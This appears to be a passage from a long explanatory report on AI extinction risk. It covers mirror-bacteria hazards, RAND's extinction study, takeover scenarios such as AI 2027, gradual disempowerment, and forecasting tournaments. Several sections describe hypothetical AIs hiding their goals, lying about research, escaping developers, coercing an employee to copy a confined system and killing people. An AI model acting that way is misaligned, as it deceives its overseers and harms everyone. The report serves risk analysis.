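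Evidence also comes from people born without particular immune defences. In The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the microbiologist David Relman compares infection with a mirror bacterium to the opportunistic infections that kill children with these conditions despite antibiotics. He thinks everyone would have several such deficiencies at once, but only against mirror bacteria. The comparison shows how much people rely on these defences, but the microbes that kill these children can feed on the body's ordinary sugars and proteins, most of which a mirror bacterium could not use.

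Nobody knows how a mirror bacterium would behave in a lung, a wheat field or the sea, and finding out directly would require making one, which the scientists want to prevent.

### Whether it would starve

Much of the food in ordinary living things has the wrong handedness for a mirror organism, so sceptics doubt that it could find enough to eat. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness, that many ordinary bacteria can live on these alone, and that many natural environments and potential hosts contain enough of them for growth. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that mirror populations might expand even on scarce food because they would have few predators.

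A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond double every day and that viruses and predators kill half of them every day. Their numbers stay level. A mirror strain that doubled only once in ten days, but that nothing killed, would multiply about

2³⁶·⁵ ≈ 100 billion

times in a year. In practice food would run out long before then, and ordinary bacteria would compete for it. But an organism that loses few of its members can survive on less food than one that has to replace half of them daily, so slow growth would not be enough to keep it rare. The example fails if predators can kill mirror bacteria without digesting them, or if cold, sunlight or hunger does the killing instead.

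At a workshop in September 2025, speakers disagreed about how serious a threat mirror organisms pose. The National Academies' summary of the workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), lists as open questions whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments, whether predators would eat them and how quickly immune systems would respond. Several speakers pointed out that nature already contains some mirror-image amino acids and sugars, so living things are not entirely unprepared. This offers limited reassurance because an organism that can use a single mirror amino acid may be unable to break down a whole mirror protein.

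Lynn Rothschild and Nicholas Adams raised a different doubt, that a newly made organism might survive poorly whatever its handedness. Biologists study organisms that exist, but the fossil record is full of others that failed. It is quite possible that the first mirror bacterium would survive poorly, but Adamala and colleagues expect mirror bacteria to evolve as they spread, and people might also improve them.

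### Efforts to prevent mirror life

Nobody has made a mirror organism, but the debate about them has moved quickly. The Debrief reports that nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025 and doubted that researchers could be left to regulate themselves. Scientists held another conference that September. Nautilus' *What to Know About Mirror Life* (2025) says that some laboratories want to build mirror cells, but according to The Biologist, the scientists who issued the original warning do not believe that anyone is now actively trying.

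Adamala and colleagues want governments to forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is much smaller than the group thinks. They would let medical research on mirror molecules continue. UNESCO's bioethics committee similarly drafted a call for a precautionary moratorium. Alta Charo, a legal scholar who spoke at the National Academies workshop, noted that nobody could enforce it. She also warned, from experience with gene editing, that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is really a ban.

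The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls the risks of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high and recommends a global forum to agree on red lines. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues for openness and for working with China, because the necessary materials and skills are spread around the world. By July 2026 RAND had also published *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which advises on how to talk to the public about the subject.

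This activity is weaker evidence of agreement among scientists than it may appear. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisers co-wrote the original warning, asked the National Academies to hold their workshop and sponsored the conference session where Stamper and Sweere spoke. The UN board and the warning's authors have largely reasoned from the same few experiments.

### A weakness that every refuge shares

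Islands, farms and isolated tribes differ in climate, food and distance from cities, but their people, crops and animals all have the same molecular handedness. A threat that exploited this shared biochemistry could make these refuges fail from the same cause, and adding more of the same kind would do little to reduce that risk.

Natural epidemics usually leave survivors partly because some people are resistant. Nobody is born with mirror-image proteins, so in an epidemic caused by mirror organisms, natural selection would have no variation in handedness to work on. People would still differ in their other defences, and some might survive because their defences worked unusually well.

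A mirror bacterium would also have to reach every refuge. American Samoa kept out influenza by stopping ships, but it could not have stopped birds or windblown dust. A sealed shelter might hold out until its food ran out. Adamala and colleagues think mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could give limited local protection but could not cover the whole biosphere. A few thousand people with protected fields would be enough for humanity to recover, if they could keep making the antibiotics without the industry that first produced them. The published warning is an argument that extinction is conceivable, but it falls well short of showing that extinction would follow.

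Computers do not share this weakness, so a mirror bacterium could harm an AI only by killing the people it depended on. Freitas thought that simple molecular machines could consume tyres, asphalt or the insulation of electrical wiring, so they might also damage the AI's own hardware.

Both threats depend on technology that does not exist. It is uncertain whether anyone could ever build Drexler's machines, but biologists are more confident that mirror bacteria are possible. Writing in Think Global Health, two people who co-wrote the warning expect that mirror bacteria could be made within 10 to 30 years. That estimate assumes human researchers. A superintelligence might need less time, but it would still need a laboratory, materials and someone or something to do the work, so controls on laboratories and suppliers could obstruct it, as they could a human group.

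## Scenario studies of an AI trying to kill everyone

An AI trying to kill everyone would have to obtain a weapon, use it everywhere and keep its own hardware running afterwards. Several researchers have examined where in these steps such a plan might fail. A team at RAND found serious obstacles to every method it examined. Other writers describe futures in which people themselves remove the obstacles, usually for profit.

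### RAND's three routes

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published RAND's study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Their hypothesis was that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out, and a single convincing scenario would have refuted it. Vermeer writes in *Scientific American* that they doubted whether numerical forecasts of extinction were much use to governments. They instead examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and counted an attempt as successful only if nobody survived.

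An AI might contribute to a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make them, or if it gained control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone directly or to make all usable farmland radioactive. Burning the places with the most fuel would also produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The ash comparison is the weakest of these three arguments, because a disaster milder than the asteroid could still kill everyone.

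Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The study is more guarded in the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, where the team says it could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but could not rule it out. In both accounts, the obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, as American Samoa did in 1918, and the AI would have to reach them after most of the people who ran its power supply were dead. The team thought that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly have shut down by then.

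The climate change scenario produced the most worrying result. Warming from carbon dioxide would leave people somewhere to live, even if they had to move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and the team judged that enough of them could leave people nowhere on Earth to live. They called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but considered AI's part in it unclear, since people could in principle do the same thing without AI. An AI would have to direct chemical production on a very large scale and hide its purpose and effects from international monitoring.

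An attacker could also combine the three threats, so that each would have to do less. The team adds that survivors of one disaster, living in a collapsed society, would be more vulnerable to later disasters, including natural ones.

### The four capabilities

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by these routes:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
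3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
4. the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these four would fail, but Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

Extinction would also take time. The AI would have to produce the greenhouse gases before they could warm the planet, and in a pandemic it would have to keep acting long after society began to collapse. People would therefore have chances to notice and respond, if they were still able to.

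The list is more useful than the verdicts on particular weapons because it applies to a wider range of plans, but two of its items are open to question. An AI might not need to survive if it had started something that continued without it, such as warming from long-lived gases, which would go on for centuries after the last computer failed. The first item rules out accidents, and the team says that warming on this scale could not be unintentional because the AI would have to hide it from human observers. That is true only as long as people can still stop what they observe. If people no longer controlled an AI, the industry growing under it could overheat the planet in full view, without anyone intending it.

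Axios lists abilities that AI would have to improve before people could lose control of it, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list does not include wanting people dead or being able to run without them, so an AI might meet the conditions for taking control well before it met RAND's conditions for extinction.

### Taking control before killing anyone

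The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, is based on this difference. It uses the Dutch surrender in 1940 as an example. At the same ratio of deaths to inhabitants, the whole world would surrender after about a million deaths.

The calculation leaves out much of what made the Dutch surrender. A German army had been fighting its way across the country for days, and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities next. The threat worked because they clearly had the means to carry it out. An AI would need comparable means, which is RAND's second capability. The Observatory suggests that an AI could rely partly on manipulating people's beliefs or hiring people with stolen money.

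The later occupation of the Netherlands is better evidence for the Observatory's main point. Control of the country allowed the occupiers to use population registers and the existing civil service to find and deport Jews, and they murdered about three quarters of the 140,000 who lived there. The rest survived, many of them in hiding, until Allied armies ended the occupation. In the discussion below the Observatory's post, a defender of the argument says that past genocides show how easily a ruler can kill a population, and that an AI would have billions of years to finish. The first claim is too strong, since even a regime with registers, police and collaborators missed thousands of people in a small, flat country. The second is harder to answer, because no outside army could rescue the whole world.

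Control would also make RAND's other conditions easier to meet, though the AI would still need a reason to kill. An AI that already ruled would have less need to hide, and could take as long as it liked to replace its human maintainers with machines. It could keep killing people faster than the survivors had children, which is all that extinction requires in the simple predator model.

One commenter objected that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about techniques for causing extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but a less convincing one of Vermeer's article, which also argues against halting AI development, because the case for a halt depends on every way that AI could lead to extinction. He thinks people value the benefits of AI too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals,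 restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research. The Observatory says it is irresponsible to wait and see what happens, and points out that RAND itself treats two of the three ways in which AI could lead to nuclear war as serious risks.

### Routes that nobody has thought of

The Observatory also sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three routes that RAND examined. The Observatory says that anyone who assumes it would is claiming to know how something far cleverer than themselves would think.

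History supports this up to a point. A strategist in 1900 listing every way to destroy a city in an afternoon would have left out the nuclear bomb. But nobody could refute the claim that an unknown method exists, and the Observatory could have given the same answer if RAND had ruled out thirty routes instead of three. A commenter asked the Observatory to name one concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The post contains none, although publishing a workable one would be unwise.

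Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend this kind of prediction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a beginner playing chess against the best program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. But the beginner's confidence comes from a long record of games, played under fixed rules by sides that start with equal pieces. No such record exists for contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and humanity would start with nearly all the resources.

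Claims about what every route to extinction requires are easier to test than claims about which routes exist. An unknown weapon would still have to reach people on remote islands, and an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would still need electricity and spare parts. If machines could not yet supply these, that would be evidence against the danger, whatever method the AI used. Moon has since helped to develop another approach that does not start from a list of weapons. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

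### Five stories about who intends it

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents five stories of how AI might cause extinction, sorted by who intends to kill.

In the first story, robots become cheap, gain legal rights and take over the workforce, until they outnumber humans as both voters and customers. Farmland is then worth more covered in solar panels, so food runs short and most of the remaining people starve, though nobody is trying to kill them. In the second, countries that no longer need to trade let fleets of drones defend their borders automatically. Each violation triggers a larger response, and leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak. In the third, robotics companies that can supply themselves go to war with their own governments, and one of them releases a pathogen. In the fourth, a small group rehearses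 an attack in simulated worlds until it works.

The fifth story is the only one in which an AI forms the intention to kill everyone. Society has confined the most capable systems to closed facilities, but a social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into copying one of them. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of people side with them and help them win the war that follows. The survivors live pleasantly for a while as the AIs secretly build a robot economy that can run without humans. The AIs then break down the biosphere, including humans, for fuel and building materials.

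The five categories cover every case because somebody either intends the deaths or does not, but they do not show how likely each case is. Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of "all or almost all" humans, so it does not require extinction. The drone war kills almost everyone, the company's pathogen kills most people, and the small group kills most or all. Only the story in which the AI consumes the biosphere accounts for the last survivors, who were RAND's main difficulty. Critch and Tsimerman consider only killing, so they leave out falling birth rates.

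### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published the best-known of these scenarios, *AI 2027*, in 2025. It has two endings. In one, the leading American company finds that its AI has lied about its research, so it slows down, brings in outside experts and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee. In the other, the company keeps racing against China.

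In the race ending, the AI is superintelligent by mid-2028 and advises the government, which nearly always follows its advice. It convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries set up special zones where AIs direct human workers in building factories, and by the end of 2028 these factories produce a million robots a month. The two AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that replaces them with a single successor, which secretly serves them both.

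People can see they are obsolete, but they live in luxury and most of them trust the AI. The AI waits to attack because it would lose almost nothing by delaying a few years and could lose everything if an attack failed. By 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI expands around people for about three months, then decides they are in the way and kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Robots then find and kill the few survivors, including those in bunkers and on submarines.

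This answers both of RAND's main objections, because the AI can survive without people before it attacks and has machines to look for the survivors. But the scenario depends on extremely fast industrial growth. If output started at a million robots a month and doubled every year, the factories would have made about 32 million more robots by the middle of 2030, or one for every 260 people. These robots would have to do all the work that keeps the AI running. *AI 2027* forecasts growth faster than a yearly doubling, since the robot economy can buy what it lacks from the human one. Growth would have to be much faster, or each robot would have to replace a great many workers.

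### What the stories have in common

Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story in their book about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer unnoticed and causes an epidemic. Sable leaves many people alive because it still needs them to maintain its hardware, and the shortage of workers makes the survivors rely more on AI and robots. Humanity dies out after Sable no longer needs it.

| Scenario | Robots | Secrecy | Human response |
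|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Tsimerman, with no intent to kill | Replace nearly all workers | None needed | People protest after losing their economic and political power |
| Critch and Tsimerman, with intent by the AI | Replace workers after the takeover | The AI hides its plans, then its robot economy | Many people side with the AI |
| *AI 2027* | Mass production before the attack | The AI hides its goals but not its factories | Most people trust the AI |
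| Yudkowsky and Soares | Spread after the epidemic | The AI hides its escape and its part in the epidemic | Survivors turn to AI for help |

Every row includes robots, for a reason given in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on an AI risk forum. An AI could kill everyone and itself without robots, or rule without them by making people work for it. But to carry on after killing everyone, it would need machines that could maintain and replace themselves. According to the post, ordinary robots and factories would probably be visible and open to attack before they were finished, with chip factories the hardest part to build. Stories with a secret attack therefore often use the molecular machines that Drexler imagined.

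The other solution is for people to want the robots. In *AI 2027*, investors put trillions of dollars into the factories and displaced workers take well-paid jobs building them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues hoped that each step towards full automation would be a checkpoint where people could stop. In the stories, people reach these checkpoints and continue because of profit, fear of a rival country or trust. This is a believable description of how companies and governments compete, but none of the stories shows that it would happen every time.

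Adding detail also makes a story less likely, even as it makes the story easier to believe. If a story needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A fair reply is that the story is only one example and many others end the same way. But having many stories helps less than it seems to if they all fail for the same reason. Every scenario in the table requires machines that can replace human workers and a public that lets someone build them.

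### Losing influence slowly

The first of Critch and Tsimerman's stories resembles *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, politics and culture without a sudden takeover, a hostile AI or any single great advance. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

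Kulveit and colleagues call the result an existential catastrophe. The process would cause extinction only if it also took away people's means of survival. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. Subsistence farmers would also have to lose their land or water, as they do in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

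RAND found that extinction would be slow, but the extra time helps only people who can still pass laws, strike or switch machines off. In a gradual disempowerment, people lose these powers first, so a famine that took twenty years might meet less resistance than an attack that took a week. However, a slow decline would also give voters and governments many years to change course, starting while they still had most of their power. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention is possible but would require substantial regulation, international coordination and new research.

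*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that their account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines. That assumption may not hold, because a society that was breaking down might stop producing advanced chips, and the process could stall before it killed anyone. If people stayed rich and comfortable while they lost control, the process would not stall, and the danger to their lives would come later, from whatever the AIs decided to do.

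### How an AI in control might cause deaths

Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research begin at this point, with AIs already in control. His 25% chance of extinction comes from three causes.

| Cause | Deaths short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
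| AIs that want people dead | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction | 4% |

The number of deaths during the takeover depends on how strong the AIs are. Weak AIs might have to kill many people to win or to prevent later resistance, and failed attempts could kill many more. A very capable AI might take over with almost no bloodshed, but could leave people more helpless afterwards. Killing could even be a disadvantage during the takeover if the AI still needed human allies.

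Humans feature so heavily in an AI's training that it might develop odd preferences about them, which could lead it to want people dead. But Greenblatt expects that an AI that reflected on its goals would settle on less specific ones.

His figure for industrial expansion comes from a chain of guesses. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care a little themselves, or others might reward them for it, such as an alien civilization they expected to meet. He then allows a 20% chance that such a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves

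0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 70%.

He also gives a 30% chance that the motive would be much stronger. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which raises the chance that most people are spared to about 75%.

A slight motive to protect people could fail in several ways. An impatient AI might care a great deal about a month's delay. Competing AIs might each fear falling behind if they stopped to protect anyone. An AI might also never act on the motive, just as human organisations often neglect tasks that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work.

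His definitions also mean that the 25% is not quite the chance that no living *Homo sapiens* remains. He counts someone as dead if an AI changed them into a completely different person without their consent, but not if they chose to become a computer copy of themselves. He includes only extinctions that AI takeover causes within 300 years.

### What it would cost to leave people alone

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. Living things contain energy and materials that it could use. If it built enough collectors around the Sun to capture most of the light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival to it, so killing them would be safer for the AI. An AI that could turn human bodies into something more useful to it would also have no reason to trade with people.

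The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should compare quantities. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Like Greenblatt, he expects sparing people to delay the industrial expansion only briefly, probably by about a month. Distant galaxies move out of reach over billions of years, so even a year's delay would lose an AI spreading through space only about one part in ten billion of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wildlife, on fictional characters and on gods they do not believe in. Because the AI would gain so little by killing people, a slight wish to see them dead would matter as much as a slight wish to spare them.

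Another commenter replied to the point about rivals that an AI civilization could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person and still use only a negligible share of its resources. If so, an AI would not have to kill people to stop them from building a competitor.

Soares does not dispute that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources. He says his post covers only a completely indifferent AI, and the full case for extinction also needs the claim that AI would not care about people at all. He believes that claim because he thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it safe altogether. An AI with a distorted concern for humans might replace them with something it preferred. *AI 2027* ends with an example, in which the AI kills everyone but keeps engineered creatures that resemble people, sit in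 offices and approve of whatever it does.

Christiano thinks indifference is one of the less likely reasons for an AI to kill everyone. He worries more about wars between AIs, in which being a few days faster could decide who won. An AI might be unable to delay its plans by a month for humanity's sake if it had rivals, though it could if it had none. Soares expects one system to win quickly enough to avoid a long struggle over resources. If Soares is right, Christiano's main reason for expecting deaths is weaker, and the outcome depends even more on whether the winning AI cares about humans.

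A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepts his reasoning but gives no more than a 10% to 15% chance that AIs would have even a slight motive to spare people, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. With a 12% chance of a motive and a 15% chance that it fails, industrial expansion would spare most people in only about 10% of cases. If the same share of the remaining cases ended in extinction as in Greenblatt's estimate, the probability of extinction from expansion alone would rise from 15% to about 54%. No experiment supports either estimate of the motive, since both concern the preferences of systems that nobody has built.

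Even an AI that wanted people to survive might do very little for them. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight motive to do so could let the oceans boil while keeping some humans alive in a shelter. This would use fewer resources than preserving the Earth, although he thinks preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of what the AI had. The survivors would depend on the AI for air, water and food.

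## What forecasters say about survivors

Greenblatt and the commenter who disputed his figures each relied on personal judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, collected such judgements from a larger group, including many people who doubted that AI was dangerous. It asked about both disasters that kill many people and disasters that leave almost nobody alive. Comparing the answers gives a rough idea of how likely the participants thought it was that someone would survive.

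### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions about subjects like foreign elections and the price of gold. The other 89 were experts, most of whom specialized in a particular danger such as AI, nuclear war or disease.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts. They also had to explain their reasoning, and the organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. Because nobody would be alive to collect a prize for predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded participants for correctly guessing others' forecasts when the dates fell after 2030.

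A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of the world's people died within five years. "Extinction" included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median forecasts for AI by 2100.

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Taken at face value, both groups' forecasts imply that humanity would survive most AI catastrophes. The experts thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups differed much less on how likely a catastrophe was to end in extinction.

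The superforecasters were far more confident that people would survive a nuclear war than an AI catastrophe. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4% and of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.07%, which implies that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that the difference arises because an AI, unlike a nuclear winter, can deliberately hunt down survivors.

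These shares are only a rough guide, because the median forecasts for extinction and catastrophe may come from different people. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, 0.01% and 1%. The medians are 2% and 0.9%, so the share is 45%. But the three people's own shares are 90%, 0.5% and 5%, and the median of those is 5%. A slow extinction might also never kill a tenth of humanity within five years, in which case it would not count as a catastrophe.

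The shares also combine very different events. Alexander infers that the forecasters saw a substantial chance of AI killing many people but not everyone, and he offers three explanations. People might fight an AI and win, a fairly limited AI might help terrorists make a weapon, or an AI might defeat humanity but let people live. A superintelligence that wanted everyone dead could be much more likely to succeed than the average across these cases suggests.

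### Why participants expected survivors

Each team summarised its members' arguments, and several teams thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone would be difficult. Tracking down all but 5,000 people would take enormous resources, so an AI would probably have to make extinction a goal in itself. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and estimated that about 10,000 people are uncontacted, twice the 5,000 threshold.

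The uncontacted peoples are a weaker example than they seem. Survival International counts 196 groups. If they total 10,000 people, each group has about 50 members on average, few enough for inbreeding and bad luck to threaten it. The Sahara has much larger communities, but many of them depend on trade for food.

Other participants doubted that an AI would bother to kill people in remote places. One team argued that it would have no reason to exterminate raccoons or people living tribal lives in places such as Papua New Guinea, because neither would pose much threat to it. Even an AI that wanted raw materials would gain little by searching every island for a few more human bodies, and it could find far more material beyond the Earth.

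This argument covers an AI that kills people because they are dangerous or useful to it. Participants with higher forecasts replied that an AI might instead change the environment for its own purposes, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, or by cooling the planet because computers work better in the cold. Remote people would then die even if nobody looked for them. The same participants thought an AI could invent technologies that nobody has considered. The Existential Risk Observatory made the same reply to RAND, and it is equally hard to test in both cases.

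Some participants expected armies to intervene. An AI that tried to seize mines, chip factories and robot plants would face several nuclear-armed countries with forces spread around the world, including under the sea. Others thought people would voluntarily hand over important systems because AI ran them more efficiently, in which case armies might have no seizure to resist.

### Disagreement that survived months of argument

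The two groups moved slightly closer together during the debate. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, reports that the AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger puts little weight on this change, partly because news during the tournament may have caused it. The published account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

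One possible explanation was that participants had too many subjects to discuss. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, met on video calls and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

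Two groups of forecasters began with median estimates of 25% and 0.1% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or the collapse of civilization, by 2100. They finished at 20% and 0.12%. Learning the answer in 2030 to one of the best questions they found for resolving their disagreement would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

The Forecasting Research Institute identifies four main sources of the disagreement: whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI, how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. The sceptics were most likely to change their minds if they saw new lethal technologies or AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The worried group cared more about progress in making AI safe, so the same evidence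 would often not persuade both groups.

The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which made a rapid extinction seem unlikely, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. That record can support very different probabilities depending on which species one counts, so it is unsurprising that the comparison failed to persuade the sceptics.

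In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI in interviews on a popular podcast. People who disagreed about existential risk mostly differed over causes and predictions, and differences in values seem to matter less. In one comparison, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

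### A thousand years instead of eighty

The sceptics and the worried group gave much closer answers when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. Both groups also gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Karger concludes that much of their disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous.

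But the long-term question also covered large falls in population and very low human well-being, as well as extinction. The sceptics' estimate may have risen because of the longer period, the wider range of outcomes, or both. A sceptic could give 30% and still think some people would almost certainly survive.

The institute came closer to measuring disempowerment when it asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. These dates don't indicate how many people would be alive at the time.

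Other surveys often combine the two outcomes. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,000 AI researchers about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median estimate was 5%. A researcher who expected AI to rule over billions of healthy people could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. The 2022 tournament defined catastrophe and extinction only by deaths, so a takeover that killed nobody would have counted as neither.

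### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin expects that an AI would kill either few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers both extinction and cases in which an AI keeps a tiny remnant alive, as people keep animals in a zoo, so his estimate for extinction alone is below 29%.

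By Levin's figures, if superintelligence killed more than 1% of people, the probability of near-total loss would be 29/37, or about 78%. The roughly comparable shares from the tournament are 18% and 25%, but the tournament used a threshold of 10% and included disasters caused by weaker AI.

Levin argues that societies can limit the damage from an attack until their defences fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. An army may protect civilians for years, but a massacre can follow soon after its defeat. He also compares the possible outcomes to those of airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers.

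The comparison with airliners leaves out how spread out people are. Everyone on an aircraft is in the same crash, but influenza in 1918 killed nobody in American Samoa and about a fifth of the people in Western Samoa. Partial losses are common in disasters that strike once and then end. Levin's pattern is more plausible for an opponent that keeps attacking after the defences fail, or for an industry that makes the whole planet uninhabitable.

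Greenblatt spreads the possible death tolls more widely. Given his 25% chance of extinction and his average toll of half of all people, takeovers that stopped short of extinction would kill an average of

(0.50 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 33%

of people. Levin expects about 89% of people to die on average in a takeover. His own probabilities give the same result if the middle cases kill half of humanity:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5)/0.37 ≈ 89%.

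This calculation leaves out all the cases in which fewer than 1% of people die, as if none of them were takeovers. If takeovers made up 10 of those 63 percentage points, the average would fall to about 70%. Part of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from how often they think an AI could take control without killing many people.

### How much the wording matters

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed them eight or ten events with known low probabilities and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

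The second answers were not necessarily better. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. Rodriguez and Harris report that the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities and may be harder to sway.

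If participants in the tournament also had trouble with very small numbers, the shares of 18% and 25% may be too high. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely might write 0.1% because it looks tiny, even if one in a million would be closer to what they believe. They would have less trouble estimating a catastrophe they considered a few per cent likely, so extinction would look like a larger part of the danger than they believed.

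The choice of participants also matters. The institute recruited whichever experts it could persuade to take part, and 42% of them had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. One participant, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with.

### What the results so far can test

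Participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since improved faster than most of them expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 questions that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely.

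These errors are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did, but weak evidence about how hard it would be to kill everyone. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour, or something comparably transformative, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median forecast of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. By their own account, faster progress would worry most superforecasters more, but they would still expect humanity to survive.

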